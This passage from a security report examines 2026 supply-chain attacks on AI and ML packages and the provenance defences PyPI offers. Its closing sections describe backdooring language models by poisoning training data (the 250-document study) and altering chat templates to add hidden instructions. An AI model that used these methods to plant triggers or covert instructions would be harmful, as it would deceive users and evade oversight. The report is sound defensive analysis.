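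On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the Trivy program. The attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on one of the two GitHub Actions components and all seven on the other. A tag is a label that a project's owner can move from one copy of the code to another, so projects that referred to a moved tag ran the malicious code without any change to their own workflows. The code stole secrets before running the real scan, which produced its usual results.

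Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, three hours after it began. But its own list of exposure times shows that the malicious program was available until 21:42 and that the main component remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the attackers automated compromising more packages with a worm, a self-spreading program that reached npm on 20 March. The worm took npm tokens from infected machines, found which packages each token could publish, and republished those packages with the malware inside. On 22 March the attackers got back into Aqua's systems and published two more malicious versions of Trivy as container images.

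### How LiteLLM's token leaked

Published accounts differ on where the attackers found LiteLLM's publishing token. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM and Berri AI* places it in the project's GitHub repository. But Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's entire pipeline ran on CircleCI, a separate CI service. Their account is the better evidence because of their roles at LiteLLM. BoostSecurity (2026) also reports that an outside researcher linked the CircleCI pipeline to the Trivy attack.

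CircleCI was where the theft happened, but apparently not its cause. CircleCI's *Reminder* to its customers states that the company found no evidence of a breach in its own infrastructure. Dholakia and Jaff blame three features of LiteLLM's set-up:

- All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the security scan could read secrets meant for publishing.
- Long-lived tokens for PyPI and for container images were available as environment variables.
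- The scan did not specify a fixed version of Trivy.

The moved GitHub tags probably played no part, because the scan ran on CircleCI. The pipeline more likely fetched a malicious Trivy program or container image, either on 19 March or after the attackers published more images on 22 March. If it did so on 19 March, the attackers held LiteLLM's token for more than four and a half days before using it. If it did so after the 22 March release, they held it for less than two days. A token that expired within an hour would have been useless by then, although the attackers might have acted faster if they had known it would expire.

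The attackers uploaded the malicious releases directly to PyPI, without going through LiteLLM's pipeline or changing its main code. LiteLLM reported that its official container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. The company had not used a fixed version of the scanner that checked its product.

Three days later, attackers did the same to Telnyx. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, which suggests stolen PyPI credentials. Datadog found that the malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware, so the same attackers were probably responsible.

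Telnyx was compromised after LiteLLM, but probably not through it, since PyPI traces both compromises to the Trivy attack. Both projects have since adopted Trusted Publishing, but attackers still released another malicious version of LiteLLM through its own pipeline in October.

### PyTorch Lightning

A later campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread between package registries. The FBI describes it as a self-replicating worm that affects both npm and PyPI. The affected project closest to model training was PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training code. On 30 April attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the `lightning` package, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which appeared 13 minutes apart according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026).

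The malware ran when a program imported Lightning, which a training script normally does near the start. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa (2026) found code to collect GitHub and npm tokens, keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and secrets from cloud secret stores. Costa advises anyone who imported either compromised version to replace every credential the machine could reach. On a training machine, that would include a model-hub token.

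The malware in the Python library Lightning could spread through JavaScript packages. The security company Snyk found code that altered npm packages on a developer's machine, raised their version numbers and published them. The malware could also add files to the victim's code repositories, including settings for the coding agent Claude Code and the editor VS Code.

Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got Lightning's credentials. Costa gives good reasons to think they did not use the project's CI:

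- The malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub.
- Someone built them with different versions of Python and the packaging tools.
- The normal workflow publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but only `lightning` received malicious versions.

The attacker also removed debugging messages from version 2.6.3 that had been left in 2.6.2, which suggests that a person was improving the malware between uploads. The malware could spread automatically, but a human probably made these first two uploads.

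Costa compared seven packages from Lightning AI, the company behind the library. Six used long-lived publishing tokens and one, `torchmetrics`, used Trusted Publishing. The attackers compromised only one of the six, so `torchmetrics` remaining uncompromised is weak evidence that Trusted Publishing protected it. A stolen token limited to the `lightning` project would also explain the pattern.

The maintainers' advisory, published as OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), told users to go back to version 2.6.1 and rebuild affected machines. Lightning AI had replaced all the credentials used in its release process, but was still investigating the cause when it last updated the advisory on 12 May. The OSV record lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, whereas Costa found malicious versions only under the name `lightning`. A scanner that relied on this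 record alone could miss the malicious package.

The attackers may also have controlled one of the project's GitHub accounts. When a researcher opened a GitHub issue to warn about the malware, the account `pl-ghost` closed it within about a minute and posted a mocking image. Lightning AI has not confirmed who was using the account. This is a reason for maintainers to have a way to warn users that does not rely on the same logins as their code.

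### From Lightning to Intercom

On the day of the Lightning attack, someone also published malicious versions of two packages from Intercom, a customer-service software company. VPNCentral's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, citing the security company Socket, reports that Intercom traced its breach to a local installation of `pyannote-audio`, a speech-processing library, which had brought in the malicious Lightning as an indirect dependency.

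If this is right, a compromised training library exposed a developer's credentials in the Intercom case, and the attackers used them to publish malware to people who had no connection with model training. The evidence is second-hand, though. Neither Intercom's *Investigation continues* nor the company's advisory, carried by OSV (2026), names Lightning as the cause. The advisory says only that the attackers used credentials from a compromised developer account.

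The malicious npm package was available from about 15:00 to 17:00 UTC. The PHP package became malicious almost four hours later, at 20:53, so removing the npm package had not shut the attackers out. Aqua also failed to shut attackers out when it left some of its old credentials working.

Intercom found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, but it found that they might have obtained the certificate it uses to sign its software for iPhone apps. Intercom revoked the certificate as a precaution, and some app developers could not build their apps until they updated.

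The malicious releases of `mistralai` (version 2.4.6) and Microsoft's `durabletask` in May were also part of Mini Shai-Hulud. Neither package is a training library. The `durabletask` stealer searched cloud secret stores, so one infected machine could expose the publishing tokens of several projects if an organisation kept those tokens in such stores.

### When a campaign grows

A simple branching model illustrates why some campaigns spread and others die out, though it is not an estimate of any real campaign. Suppose an attacker gets an average of R usable publishing credentials from each compromise and uses each one to compromise another project. One compromised project then leads to an average of R more, those lead to R², and so on.

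If R is below 1, the total number of compromised projects, including the first, approaches 1 ÷ (1 − R). That is two projects for an R of 0.5 and ten for an R of 0.9. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last. At an R of 1.5, the total reaches about 21 after five rounds.

R can be split into three parts:

R = c × h × u

Here c is the number of publishing tokens the malware captures per hour, h is the number of hours before the registry blocks the release, and u is the share of tokens that still work when the attacker tries them. Suppose the attacker takes m hours on average to try a token, and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most common. A token that works for L hours after the theft is then still usable with probability

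u = 1 − e^(−L/m)

The table assumes that the malware captures 0.8 tokens an hour and that the attacker takes 48 hours on average to try one. The first number is invented, and the second is loosely based on the delay in the LiteLLM case.

| Time until the registry blocks the release | R if tokens work for 5 days | R if tokens work for 24 hours | R if tokens work for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.73 | 0.31 | under 0.01 |
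| 2 hours 32 minutes (LiteLLM) | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 3 hours 42 minutes (Telnyx) | 2.72 | 1.16 | 0.02 |

If stolen tokens work for five days, blocking the release within an hour brings R below 1. If they work for one day, the campaign shrinks when removal takes as long as it did for LiteLLM, but grows when it takes as long as it did for Telnyx. A long-lived token has no fixed lifetime, so L is the time until its owner revokes it. Some of Aqua's old credentials still worked 18 days after it announced the first breach, much longer than the table assumes.

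The removal time also matters when judging past attacks. LiteLLM wrote that the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, which would give an R of 0.49 in the five-day column instead of 1.86. But PyPI did not receive its first malware report until 79 minutes after the upload, so 40 minutes is almost certainly wrong.

Short lifetimes help much less against a worm. If malware tries each token after five minutes on average, about 95% of 15-minute tokens will still work, and R at LiteLLM's removal time rises from 0.01 to 1.93. Trusted Publishing would still help, mainly because it leaves fewer tokens to steal. A job has to request a token for each release, so malware in an ordinary test job without permission to request one would find no token to copy.

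An average also hides large differences between packages. Many projects run Trivy in CI, so one malicious release of it could expose far more publishing tokens than a typical package. According to PyPI, the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises both resulted from the Trivy compromise. R counts credentials, not packages. The 47 npm packages in the worm's first wave belonged to only five publishers, so counting each package as a separate theft would greatly exaggerate R.

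### Who was responsible

The malware from the Trivy attack contains a comment labelling it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua warns that the label could be a false flag, but thinks it plausible that TeamPCP was involved because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. In July, the FBI named Trivy, LiteLLM, Telnyx and Checkmarx's KICS scanner as software that TeamPCP had modified. It also listed Mini Shai-Hulud and a variant called Miasma among the group's malware.

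This does not establish who carried out each later attack. Someone claimed the Lightning attack in TeamPCP's name while the malicious versions were still available, but Costa notes that nobody had independently verified the claim. TeamPCP denied responsibility for a 22 April attack on Xinference, a model-serving tool. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, the attacker took over a maintainer's account and added a credential stealer that ran on import. A criminal group may claim other people's attacks for publicity or deny its own, so neither the claim nor the denial is strong evidence.

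In May, source code for a version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared online. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever used the code in the largest supply-chain attack, measured by downloads of the compromised packages. After that, the worm's code in a package was no longer good evidence that TeamPCP had put it there. Another campaign, known as Hades, followed in June. The FBI's list of TeamPCP malware does not include that name.

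Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men aged 21 and 23 in Western Australia on 26 August, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The police and the FBI confirmed the arrests at a press conference the next day, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) also records the arrests. The police allege that both men, neither of whom has been convicted, were members of TeamPCP, and the FBI called one of them its alleged leader. The men face 14 charges between them, according to Vicens in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*.

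The police estimated that the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over half a million credentials. They put the victims' recovery costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They did not say how many of those credentials could be used to publish software, the number that would matter most for estimating R.

The arrests do not settle who attacked LiteLLM in March. The 21-year-old told KrebsOnSecurity before his arrest that he had stopped working with TeamPCP just before that attack and that at least one other person had taken over. He had an obvious reason to say so, but Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group also described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of skilled individuals without a single operator, whereas the police called it highly organised. If Larsen is right, other members could continue without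 the two men. The FBI said in August that it was investigating other suspects in several countries, and further attacks on PyPI packages followed in October and November.

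## Tampering with a package before its release, and what signed provenance shows

In most of the attacks described so far, the attackers built a malicious file themselves and uploaded it with a stolen publishing token, bypassing the project's release process. Attackers can also interfere with that process at several stages, so that the project's own pipeline builds and publishes the malicious file.

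| Stage | What an attacker can do | Does the file still come from the usual workflow? |
|---|---|---|
| Source checkout | Make the pipeline fetch code from the wrong repository, or alter the code it fetches | yes |
| Build cache | Plant altered files that the release job reuses | yes |
| Build dependencies | Compromise a package or tool that the build installs | yes |
| Built file | Alter the wheel after the build and before the upload | yes |
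| Upload | Skip the pipeline and upload a different file with a stolen token | no |

The last column matters because PyPI's main defences deal with where a file came from. Trusted Publishing controls which workflow may upload a file, and attestations record the workflow that uploaded it.

### How Trusted Publishing works

Trusted Publishing uses the same identity exchange that lets a CI job enter a cloud account without a stored key, with PyPI in place of the cloud provider. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the steps, which on GitHub are:

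1. A project owner tells PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the project. The owner can also name a GitHub environment that the job must use.
2. During a release, the job sends PyPI an identity token signed by GitHub, and PyPI compares its details with those the owner registered. PyPI also checks the repository owner's permanent ID number, so a stranger who takes over an abandoned username cannot publish.
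3. If everything matches, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes.
4. The job uploads the files with that token.

PyPI learns from this only which workflow is asking, not whether the code is safe.

Anyone who can run or change the workflow registered with PyPI can publish the package. By default, that includes everyone who can commit to the repository. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* recommends requiring a reviewer's approval for the release environment and building the files in a separate job from the one that uploads them. The separate job keeps build tools away from the identity token, but a compromised build tool can still alter the wheel that the publishing job later uploads.

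Existing publishing tokens also remain valid after a project adopts Trusted Publishing, so the project has to revoke them itself. Removing a maintainer does not remove any workflow that the person registered.

### How attestations work

An attestation is a signed statement about one file. PyPI accepts two kinds and allows one of each per file, according to its *Introduction* to the subject. A publish attestation identifies the Trusted Publisher that uploaded the file. A build provenance attestation, which follows the SLSA industry standard, links the file to a source commit, a build platform and build instructions.

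PyPI's official GitHub Action for publishing automatically creates one kind of attestation, the publish attestation. Most projects that already used the action with Trusted Publishing didn't have to change anything, according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the system. Nesbitt (2026) found in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the wheel for pip 26.2.2 had only a publish attestation.

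Older signatures depended on a private key that a developer had to keep safe for years. When PyPI (2024) introduced attestations, it gave the loss or theft of such keys as a reason to sign with an identity instead. The signing uses Sigstore, a public service, and works like this:

1. The publishing job gets an identity token from GitHub and creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
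2. It sends the identity token and the public key to Sigstore, which returns a certificate linking that key to the workflow.
3. The job signs a statement containing the file's cryptographic hash, then throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore enters the certificate and the signature in public logs.
5. PyPI checks the signature and requires proof that both log entries exist.

Everyone has to trust Sigstore to issue certificates only to the right workflows, but outsiders can monitor the logs and notice if it does not.

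If someone alters the file after signing, its hash no longer matches the one in the attestation, so attestations protect against tampering on a mirror or in storage. They don't protect against changes made before signing. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations explains that a signature proves only that the signer had access to the workflow's identity. Users must still decide whether to trust that workflow.

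An ordinary `pip install` does not require an attestation, and requiring one would be impractical while most files on PyPI lack them. A developer can set up a partial check with a lock file. The standard format, `pylock.toml`, can record each file's publisher, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that a program can compare this record with the publisher PyPI currently lists. The developer needs a tool that makes this comparison.

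### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a library for training and running computer-vision models. In December 2024 attackers published four malicious versions of it, two through the project's own workflow and two with a stolen token.

The project had a GitHub workflow that inserted branch names into a shell command. An outsider proposing a change can choose the branch's name. The attacker chose one that contained commands, and the runner executed them. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* notes that somebody had already reported this flaw.

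According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, the commands stole GitHub tokens and other secrets and altered the project's pip cache. A build cache stores files so that jobs don't have to download or build them again. Jobs from different workflows can share a cache, which makes cache poisoning possible: a job with no permission to publish can leave altered files for the release job to use.

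| Version | Published | How it reached PyPI | Publish attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December | The project's workflow, using the poisoned cache | valid |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December | The same way | valid |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | 7 December | Direct upload with an old publishing token | none |

After users reported that version 8.3.41 was causing unusually high processor use, the maintainers published 8.3.42 as a fix, without knowing that the build itself was compromised. Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library* dates the first clean version, 8.3.43, to later the same day.

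The malware harmed users by installing a cryptocurrency miner but, as far as is known, did not compromise their credentials. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

Attestations made the investigation much easier, though they did not prevent any of the malicious releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations and Sigstore's logs tied 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 to the project's normal workflow. The malicious code must therefore have been in the source repository or entered during the build, and investigators eventually traced it to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which suggested that the attacker had used a stolen token. The token was probably left over from before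 the project adopted Trusted Publishing, and the workflow could still read it.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket, a security company, reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits responded by pointing to the valid attestations. Woodruff was right about the mechanism, since the attestations correctly identified the workflow that published the files. But people who treat a signature as a sign of safety can easily read the attack as Jocher did.

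### Cache poisoning through a dependency

The Ultralytics attacker got in through a branch name, but a malicious package could give an attacker the same kind of access. Socket warns that if a compromised dependency runs in a workflow on a repository's main branch, it can steal the cache credentials and use them to reach other workflows. A malicious package in an ordinary test job could therefore poison the cache that the release job uses, even in a project that uses Trusted Publishing, where the test job has no publishing token to steal.

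The danger of cache poisoning was known before the Ultralytics attack. A researcher named Khan had used it in security tests to obtain the production deployment secrets of several large projects, including Google's web framework Angular. After the attack, PyPI advised maintainers not to share caches with release builds and to pin every build dependency to an exact version and hash. Building without a cache is slower, but releases are infrequent enough that this should rarely matter.

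### LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026

The October attack on LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, began with a key that the company had leaked five months earlier. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The company soon noticed, removed the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

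The agents on the platform needed access to GitHub to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given them a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation, with all the owner's permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took that token. GitHub does not repeat the two-factor check when someone uses such a token, even for sensitive changes.

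The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect their CI secrets, and obtained tokens belonging to two engineers. On other company systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI providers.

To publish a malicious release, the attacker had to get past two controls, one of which was review of changes to the repository that runs releases. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release job fetch its code from a malicious repository, but could not get it approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, describes the malicious repository as a look-alike of the real one.

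The other control was approval of the release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account approves it, and that account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

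The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, both on PyPI and as a container image. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. By 13:23, PyPI users could no longer install it, but the container images stayed up until about 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

The harm went beyond LiteLLM. According to Martin, the attacker tried users' stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. This fits the attacker's earlier search for AI-provider keys inside LiteLLM, but it does not show that anyone reached a training pipeline.

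### Why the hardening after March failed

LiteLLM's move to Trusted Publishing removed the kind of long-lived token that attackers had stolen in March. It did not limit what the owner of the GitHub organisation, or someone with the owner's token, could do to the release workflow.

According to LiteLLM, its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release by October. Jensen and Wang put most weight on the failure to revoke the exposed key, but also mention the token's excessive permissions and the relaxed approval rule.

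LiteLLM first said that the attacker had to defeat several independent security controls. The later account gives reason to doubt that they were independent, because the owner's token was enough to remove the review of code changes, and Jensen and Wang acknowledge that it could also have relaxed or removed the approval rule. Keeping the office device would probably have made the attack more noticeable, because the attacker would have had to change another setting that appears in the audit log, but it might not have stopped the attack.

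An approval step outside GitHub would be harder to remove with a GitHub token. npm supports staged publishing, in which a maintainer confirms a release with a second factor before users can install it. PyPI plans to add staged previews, which would let projects upload files before making them public. Staged previews would have helped in October only if making the release public required something the attacker could not get through GitHub.

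In November LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key and began using temporary keys of the kind Sigstore supports, so there is one less key to steal. Even with temporary keys, the October release would have received a valid signature, because the official pipeline did the signing.

### PyPI's provenance warnings

Until late 2026, PyPI showed attestations mostly as unfamiliar technical data. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes research with maintainers and users, which repeatedly found that people needed an explanation of what an attestation demonstrates. Each PyPI project page now has a Security tab, announced on 6 November (PyPI, 2026), that shows whether all, some or none of a release's files have attestations.

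PyPI also warns about unusual patterns. Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, describes what triggers each warning.

| Warning | What triggers it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete provenance | Only some files in the release have attestations | A maintainer built one wheel by hand |
| Inconsistent provenance | Files in one release come from different repositories or build systems | Separate systems build the Linux and Windows wheels |
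| Change of provenance | The repository or workflow differs from a previous version's | The organisation changed its name or moved its code |
| Loss of provenance | A project that used to provide attestations has stopped | A maintainer published an urgent fix by hand |

PyPI does not treat a release without any attestations as suspicious in itself, since most older releases have none.

These rules would have produced very different results in the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM:

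- **Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42:** no warning, because the usual workflow published them.
- **Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46:** a loss-of-provenance warning.
- **LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026:** no warning, because LiteLLM had never published attestations.
- **LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026:** probably no warning about a changed publisher, because the attacker changed where the release job got its code, not which job published it.

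The warnings appear at the top of the project's web page. A developer choosing a new package may see them, but a CI runner that installs the package automatically never opens that page.

Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, which closes a gap that attestations do not cover. Previously, an attacker with a stolen token could add a file to an old release. If tunekit 2.1 had only a source distribution, for example, a malicious wheel added a year later would have reached people who required exactly version 2.1 but did not check hashes, because pip prefers wheels. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

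### What happens when an installer enforces provenance

pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that resembles PyPI's loss-of-provenance warning but blocks the installation. It refuses a release whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials, and tested the rule on their 41 malicious releases.

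The rule flagged 17 of them, all from the five attacks in which the package had earlier provenance or attestations to compare with. It flagged both of the Ultralytics releases uploaded with a token, but none of the four malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases from March. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 past the rule by supplying their own evidence, since the rule checks what kind of evidence a release has, not whose it is.

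The rule does not catch malicious releases made through a subverted workflow. On npm, attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, and the rule flagged none of them. Those versions are about 3% of the 4,229 in Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware. Most attackers evidently found an easier route, though this could change as more projects stop using long-lived tokens.

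The rule also blocks genuine releases. It prevented pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. In the 90 days after the March attack, the same kind of rule would have flagged 56 genuine LiteLLM releases, because the project had begun publishing attestations but did not include them with every release. With so many genuine releases flagged, a missing attestation would hardly have stood out.

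LiteLLM may be unusual in this respect. Of 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had published provenance or an attestation with a stable release, only 19 (10%) later published a stable release without it. If PyPI projects behave similarly, warnings about lost provenance should be rare enough to investigate.

The signer's identity in a Sigstore certificate includes the Git branch or tag as well as the repository and workflow. Most PyPI projects that sign their releases do so from a new tag each time, so requiring an exact match between releases raised an alert for 84% of the sampled PyPI packages with at least two signed releases. Accepting any tag reduced the share to 14%. PyPI's own record of the publisher omits the branch and tag.

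### How common attestations are

Published figures range from a few percent to 40% because they count different things.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 through Trusted Publishing | more than 20% |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 with an attestation | 17% |
| Sampled PyPI packages with regular releases that have an attestation on at least one | 40% |
| Packages whose latest release has an attestation, across four registries | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |

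The upload figures come from PyPI (2025), which also counted more than 50,000 projects using Trusted Publishing. Users uploaded about 3.9 million files that year, so the 17% with attestations amounts to roughly 660,000 files. Santos-Grueiro's 40% covers only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, which excludes the many projects that rarely publish.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figures. It covers PyPI, npm and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and its figures include abandoned packages, many of which had their last release before attestations existed. The 40% figure is probably more relevant to a training job, since the libraries used in training tend to be active. But a job with dozens of indirect dependencies will almost certainly include some that have no attestations.

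### Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

An attestation identifies the workflow that published a file. To find out whether the file matches the project's public source code, someone has to rebuild the package and compare the two files. A build is reproducible if the same source, build environment and instructions always produce an identical file.

Packages from Linux distributions such as Debian are easier to rebuild because the distributions build them on their own machines and record how. PyPI accepts finished files from developers, who may have built them on a laptop or in any CI system. An outsider therefore has to work out the source version, tools and build instructions before rebuilding a PyPI package.

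Solarin and colleagues tested how often a program can do this without human help. Their study covered 34,005 packages from the four registries. The program works in three stages:

1. It looks for the source commit and build tools, using attestations, files in the package and the linked source repository.
2. It rebuilds the package with the registry's standard commands.
3. It compares the new file with the published one.

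Two packages count as a match if they are identical in every byte, if they contain identical files packed slightly differently, or if they differ only in a short list of items such as documentation and generated metadata. Requiring identical bytes would reject many packages over harmless differences such as timestamps.

Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package. The share of all packages that can be verified is lower, because many rebuilds are never completed. The main obstacle was finding the right source commit, and between 15% and 42% of packages did not list a valid repository. Most mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool or a file generated by the project's CI system. Packages with attestations were easier to verify, but mainly because projects that use attestations also tend to have tidier build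 processes.

At these rates, a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. If a program rebuilt 1,000 honest releases, between 130 and 470 would fail to match, and one malicious release would be hard to pick out among them. A mismatch would be much stronger evidence if all of the project's earlier releases had matched.

Rebuilding could have exposed the attacks that attestations missed. A clean rebuild of Ultralytics 8.3.41 would not have used the poisoned cache, so it should have produced a file without the miner. Rebuilding LiteLLM 1.107.0 from its genuine source code should also have revealed the difference, but repeating the project's altered release job would have fetched the malicious repository again and could have reproduced the malware exactly. Partly for this reason, Solarin and colleagues use standard build commands instead of the project's own workflow, although packages with unusual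 build steps then fail to match.

Rebuilding cannot detect malicious code an attacker has added to the genuine source repository, because the rebuilt package will contain it too. Rebuilding also takes time, so it protects early users only if it finishes before they install the release.

Google's OSS Rebuild already rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry, and people step in when automation fails. The program from Solarin and colleagues verified about twice as many packages in a direct comparison. Further progress depends largely on registries and developers publishing the exact source commit, tool versions and build commands with each release. Even current build provenance does not fully provide these details.

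## Tampering with models and training data

Most of the malware in these attacks copied credentials and did not interfere with training, but the same access would have let it change the model. Malicious code inside a training job can reach the data, the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and every file the job saves, before anything is uploaded. Someone with a stolen hub write token or storage key can change only files that a job has already stored, but can do so weeks later and from any computer.

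### Changes during and after training

| Target | Malicious code inside the job | A thief with write access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Can alter examples as the script reads them, leaving the stored dataset intact | Can alter the stored dataset, which affects later jobs |
| Weights | Can change them in memory or while the script saves them | Can replace the saved file |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads | Can save an altered version | Can replace it |
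| Configuration | Can change settings that control how the model loads | Can do the same |
| Evaluation results | Can report false scores | Can edit the scores on the model's page |

A change made with a hub token usually leaves a record. Hugging Face's repositories use Git, so replacing a file adds an entry to the repository's history with a time and an account name. The name is the token owner's, so the change looks like the owner's own work, and someone with write access can also erase older history. Storage buckets may keep less of a record, because cloud providers generally log changes to individual files and keep old versions only if the customer has turned those features on.

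Tampering inside the training job leaves no separate log entry, because the job uploads the altered model as it would any other. There may also be no clean copy to compare it with, since the job saved only the altered model.

An altered model can do harm by running the attacker's code on the machine that loads it, or by giving different answers than the original would.

### Code that runs when a model is loaded

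Many models are distributed as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions import and call Python functions, which is necessary for complicated objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the file can name almost any function, including one that runs system commands. An attacker's command can therefore run while the model is loading, before anyone uses it.

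Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials, and the fake Alibaba packages also hid their stealer in model files. A thief with a write token could put a stealer into a model that people already use. The stealer would run on every machine that loaded the model and could collect more hub tokens, much as attackers use stolen publishing tokens to compromise more packages.

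Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this risk. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of their layout, but no executable code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several formats besides pickle that can run code when loaded, including ONNX and H5, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used ONNX.

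PyTorch reduces the risk from pickle files with "weights-only" loading, the default since version 2.6, which permits only a short list of functions. Models that need other functions won't load this way. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found at least one such model in 219 of them (15.4%). Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load.

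Pickle was still common in March 2025, when 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. Many of these repositories also had a safetensors copy that a program could load instead, so the share of users exposed was smaller. About 21% had only pickle.

Scanners that search for known dangerous functions can miss new attacks. Kellas and colleagues built two test models that got past two leading scanners, while Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless model with over a million downloads. The researchers' own tool analyses a library's source code to find which functions its models need, then blocks all others. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Users whose harmless models won't load have a strong incentive to turn the tool off.

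Safetensors protects only the weight file. Some models come with their own Python code because their design is not part of Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. Transformers runs that code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, so a thief who altered the code could attack those users without changing the weights.

Most chat models also have a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the text format the model expects. The Transformers library runs templates in a restricted environment, which should stop them from running system commands. An altered template could still add a hidden instruction to every conversation, changing the model's behavior without changing its weights.

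### The 250-document study

An attacker can also teach a model harmful behaviour by altering its training data, which is known as data poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

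Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. The researchers intended the backdoor to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

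With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The main runs used 20 text tokens of training data per parameter, so the same 250 documents, about 420,000 text tokens in total, made up a shrinking share of the data:

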